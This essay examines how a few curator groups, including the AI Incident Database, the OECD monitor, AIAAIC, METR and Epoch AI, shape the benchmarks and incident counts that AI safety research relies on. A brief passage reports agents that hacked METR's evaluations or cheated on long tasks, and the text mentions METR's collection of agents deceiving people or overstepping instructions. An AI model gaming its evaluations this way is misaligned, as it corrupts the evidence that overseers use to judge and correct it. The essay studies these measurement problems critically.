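# How small curatorial groups shape the empirical record that AI safety research relies on

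## What counts as evidence, and who keeps it

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it, seldom gather all their own evidence. A paper on whether AI models have become more dangerous will usually cite scores from tests that other people wrote or counts of accidents that they collected. The scores, the counts and the individual cases behind them make up the field's empirical record, and small groups keep a good part of it. These groups limit what everyone who relies on them can observe by choosing what to include, how to score or label it, and when to change it.

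### Three kinds of collection

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which a community uses to compare AI systems. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into three parts: a task, which specifies what output should follow from what input; a test dataset, which is separate from the training data and usually pairs inputs with the desired outputs; and a metric, which turns the model's performance into a number. For example, in MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research nonprofits METR and Epoch AI built together, an AI agent (a system that works through a job on its own) has to recreate an existing complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete such tasks even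 when a human would need weeks.

An evaluation suite is a maintained collection of tests, together with the software that runs them. Its maintainers add and drop tests as models improve, whereas a benchmark is meant to stay fixed so that scores remain comparable. The terms are used loosely, and many people would call METR's best-known suite a benchmark too. That suite began with tasks such as debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models. In a newer task, a model designs an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. They found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

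An incident database is a collection of reported events in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A typical entry is the wrongful arrest of a person whom a facial recognition system had picked out. Others are less dramatic, such as an entry in the OECD's monitor on students who used AI to cheat in exams, where the type of harm is listed as "public interest".

Anyone with access to a model and a test can run the test again. An incident database depends on past events that can't be repeated, and on somebody, usually a journalist, having written about them.

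### From a published sentence back to its source

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's widely read yearly AI Index, reports that documented AI incidents continued to rise, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a 55% increase.

Both numbers come from the AI Incident Database. An incident there is one event, and a report is one article or document about it, so the 362 are events for which somebody opened an entry. Anyone can submit to the database, and the site encourages people to do so when in doubt. The two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, resolve the submissions and maintain the entries. Atherton also brings in many cases himself. The database credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for anonymous contributors and 93 for Khoa Lam, the next named contributor.

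The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of an AI incident because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what artificial intelligence is. According to the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, editors instead accept or reject reports using a growing set of rules in an Editor's Guide, which they can amend. Some cases are hard to judge by these rules. According to the Mozilla Foundation, which has funded the project, staff and volunteers debated whether a joke could count as an AI harm after a fake image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket fooled thousands of people.

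So the AI Index's sentence depends indirectly on the judgement of a handful of people who are still writing their rules. The sentence can still be correct, and the Index qualifies it with the word "documented". But a 55% rise could reflect more harm from AI, more newspaper coverage of it, or more time for editors to spend. The two totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Scores depend on people's choices in the same way. METR publishes a chart of AI agents' "time horizon", meaning the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert needs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, reports that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. METR assembled a set of tasks and paid software developers to do them. It then gave the same tasks to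 AI agents and, whenever an agent succeeded, logged how long the human had taken. The doubling time therefore depends on which tasks and developers METR chose and how it defined success.

### Curators and the people around them

Both trails lead to curators. A curator is a person or group that decides what enters a collection, how to label it, and when it changes or closes. One organisation can be a curator and have other roles too.

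A dataset's curator is whoever keeps correcting its wrong answers, adding items and deciding when to withdraw it, whether or not they wrote any of the original items. Writing a dataset is not enough to make someone its curator, since an author can publish it and move on. Researchers produce many test sets; Eriksson and colleagues cite a count of 15 new AI safety datasets in the first two months of 2024 alone.

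The Stanford team that quotes the incident count uses the record but does not keep it. Users have some influence because they choose which numbers to repeat, but they cannot add or remove entries. Some organisations both keep records and use them. The OECD, for example, runs an incident monitor and also published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a policy paper that analyses the monitor's data.

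Developers build the models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls them "model providers", such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and separates them from "evaluation providers", who design benchmarks, publish scores and retire outdated tests. The second category is close to that of curator but leaves out people who collect incidents. Developers also see evidence that outsiders mostly do not, including user data and the results of internal attempts to make their models misbehave.

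Regulators can order a company to run tests or disclose results, but they too depend on curators, because they cannot observe a model's abilities directly and have to act on public scores, incident reports and press coverage. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a legal category that requires standardised evaluation. The roles of regulator and curator overlap somewhat here too, since Eriksson and colleagues point out that the Act's Board and Scientific Panel are themselves supposed to help develop benchmarks.

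### Six groups that keep the record

The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt American nonprofit with three voting board members. McGregor is its executive director and Atherton its lead editor. Six people at the Digital Safety Research Institute, including McGregor, support the work, most of them as engineers. McGregor (2026) writes in *Funding the AIID* that the database holds over 5,000 reports, collected and annotated by hand over eight years on a tight budget. He also reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and names central banks and intergovernmental organisations among those who rely on the data.

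AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope, covering controversies as well as incidents. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an independent public-interest initiative, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, counted more than 1,500 incidents and issues in it, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal, research and other reports. More than 25 volunteers helped redesign AIAAIC's categories. Only one of the paper's 16 authors, Charlie Pownall, gives AIAAIC as his affiliation.

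The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, works at a different scale and with a different method. An expert group wrote the definitions for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but software does the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models made by OpenAI then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated matters. Another OpenAI model writes the summary and assigns the type of harm. About 1,000 events go into this process each day, and the OECD gives both ten and thirty as the number that come out. It also warns that it does not independently verify the news.

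The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a university group, keeps open databases of AI risks and of measures against them. The associated AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents that others have gathered and collects none itself. One researcher, Simon Mylius, developed and leads the tracker, according to his MIT FutureTech staff page. He curates the classifications but has no say over which incidents are available to classify.

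METR and Epoch AI mainly keep measurements. METR, a nonprofit founded in 2023 in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. The Star called it a 30-person organisation in April 2026. By November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy team. It keeps a task suite, several benchmarks, and a collection of incidents in which AI agents deceived people or overstepped their instructions. The incidents come from developers' public reports, METR's own tests, and what companies have told METR privately.

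Epoch AI is also a nonprofit and, like METR, relies mainly on donations. It started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It now maintains databases on AI chips, data centres and the computing power used to train models, runs its own evaluations, and created FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed 22 staff in March 2026. At least two people have had roles at both organisations. Jean-Stanislas Denain was a senior researcher at Epoch in March and on METR's technical staff by November, and Ajeya Cotra, who was on Epoch's board in March, was also listed by METR in November.

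### What curators decide

These groups work differently, but each has to decide on scope, inclusion, labelling, scoring, release, revision and retirement. Most of the technical vocabulary of measurement is about what can go wrong in one of these decisions.

Scope is the choice of what the collection covers, and it raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. METR's time-horizon tasks come from programming and AI research, so a long horizon on them is evidence about that kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about how many office jobs AI could replace, though some executives have read the chart that way. Some critics doubt the narrower claim too. The Star reports that the AI researcher Nathan Witkin argued in January 2026 that the method's problems are so severe that it is close to useless.

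Inclusion is the choice of particular items within that scope, as with the Pope's jacket. The OECD also has to decide whether an event harmed someone or only could have, because it puts the two under different headings.

Labelling comes next, and the same item can take several labels. The AI Incident Database lets outside groups apply their own classification schemes to its incidents, and its *List of taxonomies* shows how much their interests differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies harms that matter to public policy. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for and what technically went wrong. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators independently assign the CSET labels to every incident before a peer review. AIAAIC's volunteers used disagreements between their annotations to revise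 the definitions, week after week, until they had nine main categories of harm and 69 subcategories.

Scoring can require human judgement. Software can check whether a rebuilt program works, but METR's researchers had to judge whether a model's proposed evaluation was useful. Even automatic checks leave room for judgement. METR found runs on long tasks that looked successful until someone noticed that the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. The curator has to decide whether to count such a run as a failure, a void attempt or, on a generous view, evidence of another kind of ability.

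Curators also decide whether to release their test items. Published items may end up in the data that developers train on. This contamination inflates scores because the model has already seen the questions. The usual remedy is a held-out set of items that the curator keeps from developers so that results can be checked independently. But outsiders cannot inspect secret questions for mistakes, and secrecy may not always work as intended. Dave and colleagues simulated the market for AI models and compared public with private benchmarks. Going private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test in the real world, which seems the right weight to give it.

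A revision can change existing records as well as future ones. When the OECD moved to language models in November 2024, it also began relabeling its older incidents with the new method to make the whole series consistent. METR revised its task suite in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones.

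Such additions delay saturation, the point at which leading models all score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to study long-run trends with them. Its researchers responded in December 2025 with a statistical method for combining many benchmarks into one scale. Curators may consider retiring a saturated benchmark, but doing so ends a series of comparable scores. An incident database has no top score, but if its editors stop adding cases, the yearly count falls just as it would if AI systems had done less harm.

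## How concentrated the sources are

People use "concentration" to describe at least three ways AI research can depend on too few sources. Researchers may run most experiments on a few datasets, a few institutions may have created the datasets that everyone uses, or a few people may control every later revision of those datasets.

The number of tests a field relies on can vary independently of the number of people who control each test. A thousand laboratories could share one test that a large open committee revises, and another field could have hundreds of little-used tests, each controlled only by its author.

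Several studies have measured use and creation, but the main ones do not measure control over revision. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) come closest in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They argue that the institution that maintains a benchmark decides which tasks to add, how to compute scores and what counts as failure, even when the code and data are open. They do not count the decision-makers.

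### The Gini coefficient

Most of these studies summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It compares every dataset's number of uses with every other's. For n datasets with uses x₁ to xₙ and a mean of x̄ uses, the coefficient is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄).

G is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally. Suppose they use five datasets 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times respectively. The mean is 20. The differences between the ten possible pairs are 1, 3, 8, 78, 2, 7, 77, 5, 75 and 70, which add up to 326. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 652. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, so G is about 0.65.

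With five datasets, G cannot exceed 0.8, even if one dataset gets every use. Researchers therefore often multiply it by n/(n − 1), which raises the maximum to 1 and the 0.65 to 0.815.

The coefficient can mislead in two ways. If two datasets split all the research in a field equally, G is 0, even though the whole field depends on those two datasets. G also rises when little-used datasets are added. Adding five datasets with one use each to the example raises G from 0.65 to 0.76, while the leading dataset's share of all uses falls from 80% to 76%. So a rising Gini may mean that researchers are concentrating on the most popular datasets, or that they are producing more datasets that few people use.

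### Dataset use before ChatGPT

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) made what they describe as the first field-level measurement. They used records from Papers With Code, a site where volunteers and software logged which datasets each paper used. They grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 by task, such as face recognition or machine translation, and calculated a corrected Gini for each task in each year. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. After controlling for the size and age of the task communities, they estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, the branch that produced today's chatbots, and even its direction there depended on the statistical model.

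To see who had created the datasets, the team credited each one to the institution of its paper's last-named author. They analyzed 43,140 dataset uses, covering 1,933 datasets and 26,535 papers, and counted a paper that used three datasets as three uses. More than half of the uses were of datasets from twelve institutions, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80. Crediting only the last author is crude, since many datasets come from collaborations.

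The same study found that most task communities created more datasets than they borrowed from other tasks, but used the borrowed ones more. Some of the rise in the Gini coefficient may therefore come from new datasets that were little used. The team excluded datasets that only their creators had used, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) examined 3,765 language and vision benchmarks. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision, the top 5% appeared in as many as the rest. Age explains part of this, because older datasets have had more time to gain users. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% in language and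 the top 21% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest.

Ott's team also used data from Papers With Code, so the two studies agree partly because they share a source. Both describe the field before ChatGPT's release.

### Influence over language-model benchmarks

Cebrian and colleagues brought the measurement up to June 2025. They selected 134 benchmarks with public papers, code and data from a registry kept by the company Evidently AI. They gave each an "authority" score, equal to the logarithm of its citations plus a quarter of the logarithm of its stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Users give stars to projects they like. They divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions. The leading institution held about 31% of the total and the top three about 49%. By comparison, the most prolific developer had made about 17% of the AI models in their sample.

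They describe concentration as broadly stable. Their best estimate is a decline of roughly 14% a year, but the margin of error includes zero.

The trend in concentration is more believable than the reported levels. The paper's text gives a Gini of 0.89 for institutions, but a chart gives almost the same number for countries, and a table of robustness checks uses a baseline of 0.675. The paper also reports a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042. An institution with a 31% share would alone contribute 0.31², or 0.096, so the index and the share cannot both be right. The team also used a language model to infer where each author worked. We can safely conclude that influence is very unequal, but the claim that three institutions hold half of it deserves little weight.

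The sources look much less concentrated when individual test runs are counted. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community repository of evaluation results, the largest source supplied 3.5% of the runs, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, supplied 2.0%. But six of the seven most-run entries have nearly the same number of runs, between 4,574 and 4,662, as one would expect if a single leaderboard had put thousands of models through the same six tests. If so, the influential choice was which tests to group together, and counting each test separately hides that influence.

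### Which safety tests people use

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, for testing or improving the safety of language models. The datasets' authors came from 156 organisations, 101 of which had contributed to only one dataset. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI had each contributed to 15. Sixteen of the twenty most prolific organisations were in the United States. One of the other four was Bocconi University in Italy, where three of the review's four authors work. Of the 144 datasets, 113 were entirely in English.

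The team examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, in July 2024. Only 16 releases included any quantitative safety results. Developers reported results on just 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared in only one release. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, a test of social bias, in six. The team also looked at nine popular benchmark collections, which used 26 safety datasets in total. Of these, 17 appeared in only one collection.

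Some of the 144 datasets did not exist when the developers ran their tests, so the comparison somewhat overstates how selective developers were. Still, more than two thirds of the datasets date from 2023 or later, while the five that developers used most date from 2020 or 2022.

The best safety benchmarks do not necessarily get the most attention. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks on three safety problems. They found a strong correlation (0.71) between how fast a benchmark gathered citations and the h-index of its most prominent author, a measure of how often other researchers cite that person's papers. Benchmarks with working code also gathered citations faster than those with no accessible code, but the quality of the code made no detectable difference. The team used citations because there is no central record of which benchmarks people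 run. They warn that the correlation with h-index does not establish a cause, since prominent researchers may build better benchmarks.

Developers still rarely report the same safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares seven leading models on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. Almost all the developers report results on the best-known capability tests, but most of the safety results are missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the safety benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a score on StrongREJECT, a security benchmark. According to the report, developers do test for safety internally but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

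Even the shared capability tests change quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026, developers no longer reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that had been a standard for years. Saturation is the likely reason, although developers can also drop a test because it is expensive or the result would be unflattering.

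### Whether scattered use contradicts the thesis

Even TruthfulQA appeared in just over a quarter of the releases. If developers rarely report the same safety tests, it is hard to argue that a few tests dominate the field, and harder still to argue that one flawed test could mislead everyone who works on safety.

But a field can use many tests while each claim depends on very few people. Of the 16 releases with safety results, 11 relied at least partly on data the developer did not disclose, and three relied only on such data. For those three, the company that built the model also chose the questions and decided how to score the answers, and outsiders could not inspect either. Nobody can use a common test to compare the safety of two such models. Using many different tests therefore makes the field less dependent on any single curator, but it also leaves fewer people able to check a given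 safety claim.

### From concentration to shared error

Concentration matters mainly because it could lead a whole field to believe something false without noticing. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Researchers judge AI systems largely from benchmark scores and collected cases.
2. A small number of collections supply most of this evidence.
3. Every collection has errors and gaps that result from its makers' choices.
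4. People who use the same collection inherit the same errors, so further studies do not cancel them out.
5. Few people can correct a collection, and its users have little reason to build a rival.

Conclusion: a field can be wrong in one direction while its confidence grows.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the harms of benchmarking come from normal practices that each participant could defend. For example, it is sensible for a researcher to use the standard test because reviewers expect it.

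Averaging results across studies doesn't remove an error in a test they all share. If ten different tests each misjudge a model by about 5 points, independently of one another, their average will typically be off by only about 1.6 points, which is 5 divided by the square root of ten. If ten studies all use the same test, their average is still off by about 5 points. The error matters less when it affects every model equally, because the models' ranking stays the same.

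There is good evidence that a few collections dominated machine learning before 2022, but the evidence for safety is patchy. For capabilities, this concentration may not matter much, because a field loses little by relying on a few benchmarks if most of them carry nearly the same information. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though most model-benchmark pairs had no score. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they had in common. Using five benchmarks, they could predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

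This reply is fair but limited, because tests with the same blind spot would also predict one another, so the result cannot show that the scores are valid. Most of the scores come from mathematics, coding, general knowledge and agent tasks, which makes them a poor guide to whether five safety tests could stand in for the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that predictable benchmarks are still worth running, for instance to find where a model fails or to detect contamination.

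The least certain part of the argument is that errors persist because few people can correct or replace a collection. Without data on who controls revisions, the claim about correction rests on examples. To study replacement, Cebrian and colleagues simulated evaluators who either chose popular benchmarks or occasionally published new ones. Even a low rate of new benchmarks ended the dominance of a single test, whereas discouraging people from using overused tests made little difference. Real researchers seem less willing to adopt new benchmarks than the simulated evaluators were, judging by Koch and colleagues' finding that many new datasets were little used.

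Eriksson and colleagues recount Koch and Peterson's argument that when publication depends on a top score, the safest choice for a researcher is to refine methods that already work. A dataset can then steer which questions people study even if every answer in it is correct. The measurements of concentration do not by themselves establish that this happens. In *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, a short summary of the 2021 study, Koch (2023) calls the risks to knowledge and ethics "potential implications" and says that they are not empirical findings.

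### The case for a few shared tests

Research on AI models for satellite imagery shows what can happen without a shared core. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of the papers it could compare used none of the top ten. As a result, nobody can say which model is best. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported the same model on the same benchmark with nominally the same method, and in 47 of those their scores differed by 5 points or more. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

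The Gini coefficient for this literature is 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for a typical machine learning task. A field can evidently have a moderate Gini without a common standard of comparison. Corley and colleagues want their field to become more concentrated, with everyone using the same core tests and the same piece of software.

Cost is another reason there are few curators. Some datasets require medical records or logs from self-driving cars, which only a few institutions hold. Hard questions are also expensive to write. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that a question distinguishes between leading models only if it is about as difficult as those models can handle, so fewer experts can write such questions as models improve. In their formal model, they assume rather than derive that the cost of replacing questions that have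 become too easy rises at an accelerating rate, and their data on expert pay come from a single commercial platform, micro1. Their explanation of why so few groups do this work is more persuasive. A good benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, but its maker captures only part of that value and so invests too little. On this account, the small number of curators may be due more to a lack of money than to anyone's wish to control the field.

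Small teams can also apply one set of rules consistently and publish quickly. Röttger and three colleagues put a first catalogue of 44 safety datasets online in January 2024, almost a year before the cutoff date of their full review. Two of them assessed every candidate dataset. Stanford HAI similarly says it prefers the AI Incident Database as its main source of incident counts because the records are reliable and stable. It accepts that the database adds incidents more slowly and tilts towards English-language news.

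These are good reasons for many researchers to use the same test and for expecting few institutions to create the hardest tests, but weaker reasons for leaving later changes to the same few people. After the first 44 datasets, the SafetyPrompts team asked other researchers what was missing and added 51 more from their suggestions.

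## How incident databases decide what to count

Before an event enters the AI Incident Database, an editor has to decide whether it was an AI incident. In *Editor's Story*, Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe their work as editors, and Khoa Lam calls this decision the most important challenge of the job. The OECD and AIAAIC make the same decision differently, which is one reason the three databases' totals are so far apart.

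### Three definitions

The AI Incident Database has no final definition of an incident, but its editors use a working one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Since an allegation is enough, editors do not have to establish that the harm happened. The database also includes near harm, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Editors put warnings about harm that has yet to occur into a separate category called "issues".

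The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly have led to one of these harms but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard. A self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition, but an incident in a collection that counts near misses.

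AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, as quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). A harm that never becomes public therefore cannot meet the definition. AIAAIC also collects controversies, so its entries include Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its Firefly model and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene judged that the journals' lapse would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

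### From a news story to an entry

Most submissions to the AI Incident Database are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, corresponded with contributors and learned that most send in articles they happen to come across. A few set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Editors then work out what happened, when, who deployed the system and whom it harmed. They try to separate a story into distinct incidents, although they sometimes group related events under one title.

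The OECD automates these steps. A language model classifies a news event from its summary, then a model classifies each article about the event, and the event gets the most common label. If the summary suggests an incident but two of the three articles describe a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard. The software then compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and another model determines whether to merge them.

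The software adds new articles to an existing entry for four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. This is a serious weakness for AI harms, because coverage of a single case can continue for years. A chatbot user's death may make the news when it happens, again when the family sues, and again when the company settles.

AIAAIC works more like the AI Incident Database, in that anyone can submit a case and someone reviews it before publication. But it is harder for outsiders to study. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC shared its list as an online spreadsheet, kept contributors' details private and reserved its data on harms for premium members. The AI Incident Database published weekly copies of its data, including the names of submitters. As a result, its contributors' habits are much better known, and they attract more criticism.

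### Why the totals differ

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. No comparable figure exists for AIAAIC, but in May 2024 Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents there and 657 in the AI Incident Database.

By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had grown to about 17,629 entries. More than a third are hazards, many of which most people would not consider events involving an AI system. Recent hazards included a UN official's call for regulation, a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI agents could take over the internet, and a study that modelled language models as a "cognitive virus".

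Even without the hazards, the OECD has more than six times as many incidents. Its software scans far more news, in more languages, than volunteers can read. It also counts some stories more than once. On 12 September 2026, for example, the monitor listed one hazard about AI executives calling for slower development and another about two of the same executives agreeing to slow down.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the gap comes from double counting. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, a language model found 85 matching entries, but only four individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database, the smaller collection, had only 14 matching entries, but eight were individual cases.

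A broader comparison favours the OECD. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of corporate disclosures, merged all three databases, dropped the OECD entries that involved no actual harm, and combined records of the same event. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and matched nothing in the other two databases. Most of the OECD's extra incidents are therefore probably real additions. Double counting is likely to be worst for cases that stay in the courts and the press for a long time.

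### Six filters between a harm and an entry

All three collections miss most incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters, each removing different cases.

1. Detection: somebody has to notice the harm. Slow and subtle harms drop out here. A credit-scoring model might penalise the residents of certain postcodes for years without any of them finding out.
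2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. This removes harms that people blame on a careless official or on bad luck.
3. Recording: somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Private conversations and organisations that keep few records are the main losses. Paeth and colleagues add that a system's logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed.
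4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. Confidentiality agreements and national security remove cases at this point, as does a victim's lack of money for a lawsuit.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Stories in local outlets, or in languages that the curators do not follow, tend to disappear.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. The dispute over Adobe's training images passes this filter at AIAAIC and might fail it elsewhere.

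Curators control only the last two filters. With better editing, they can include more incidents reported in the foreign press, but they cannot include harms that nobody noticed.

The losses multiply across the six filters. If nine out of ten harms of one kind pass each filter, about 53% reach the database (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If only half of another kind pass each filter, fewer than 2% reach it. The first kind would then look about 34 times as common as the second even if both were equally common. These pass rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user has a good chance of becoming an entry, while the credit-scoring model has almost none.

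### Who finds the cases

As of the spring 2026 count, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous people.

Even among the named contributors, a few people submit most of the reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. In Agarwal and Nene's data from May 2024, the top seven sources supplied about 70% of incidents. The seven included the anonymous group and AIAAIC, so the two databases are not fully independent.

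The overlap between submitters and editors is partly deliberate. Atherton and colleagues reported that half of the editors active in 2023 had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents, and they invited readers to take the same route. This is a sensible way to recruit people who know the work, but it also means that the people who propose most of the cases belong to the same small group as the people who judge them.

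The editors' interests affect which incidents the database contains. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that the cluster reflected the editors' choices more than the frequency of harm. They were probably right, because two years earlier, when asked for an interesting incident, Atherton had listed six about ShotSpotter and expressed an interest in mapping the reporting on it.

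In a more recent cluster, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of AI-generated media around an election there prompted a search backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

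The Kosovo search is also a good argument for small expert groups. One editor noticed that the international press had overlooked a set of cases and added them within weeks. But the search also makes it harder to use the database to compare countries or years.

The number of articles under each incident is no better a measure of public interest, because a single submitter often supplies most of them. One submitter told Richards and colleagues about searching for more articles until new ones added nothing of interest or time ran out.

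### What counts as one incident

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues, most of whom have worked on the database for years, describe several cases that no simple rule could resolve.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families fell into severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The incident has no definite start, because it is unclear when the algorithm first influenced decisions, and no definite end, because a child's removal from home continues to do harm long after the software is gone. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but an editor could just as reasonably have counted the harm to each family as a separate incident, which would have made the total far higher.

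Each entry in an incident database adds one to the total, whether it covers one car crash or a dozen. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Many cover one collision each, but another covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The reports behind such an entry often lack the technical details that editors would need to separate the crashes.

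As a remedy, the editors propose the "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors could attach variants to the original entry instead of opening new ones. This would suit chatbots and translation software, which can make the same mistake with thousands of people. But it would make the yearly total even less informative about the amount of harm, because a fault would count once whether it hurt one person or thousands.

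Some harms have no identifiable victim. One entry concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, so the case belongs in the database only if polarising political debate is itself a harm to society, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one. The editors chose to include such cases but admitted they were among the hardest to compare with others.

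The choice of unit can greatly change a result. In the search for self-harm cases, Mengesha and colleagues also had the language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. It estimated a total of 10,014 to 110,025 instances across the 12 matching entries from 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of them. One covered a statement from OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

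### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose that the editors solved all these problems. The number of incidents would still say little about whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because it depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure is the rate most readers want to know. The six filters together determine the chance that a harm is recorded.

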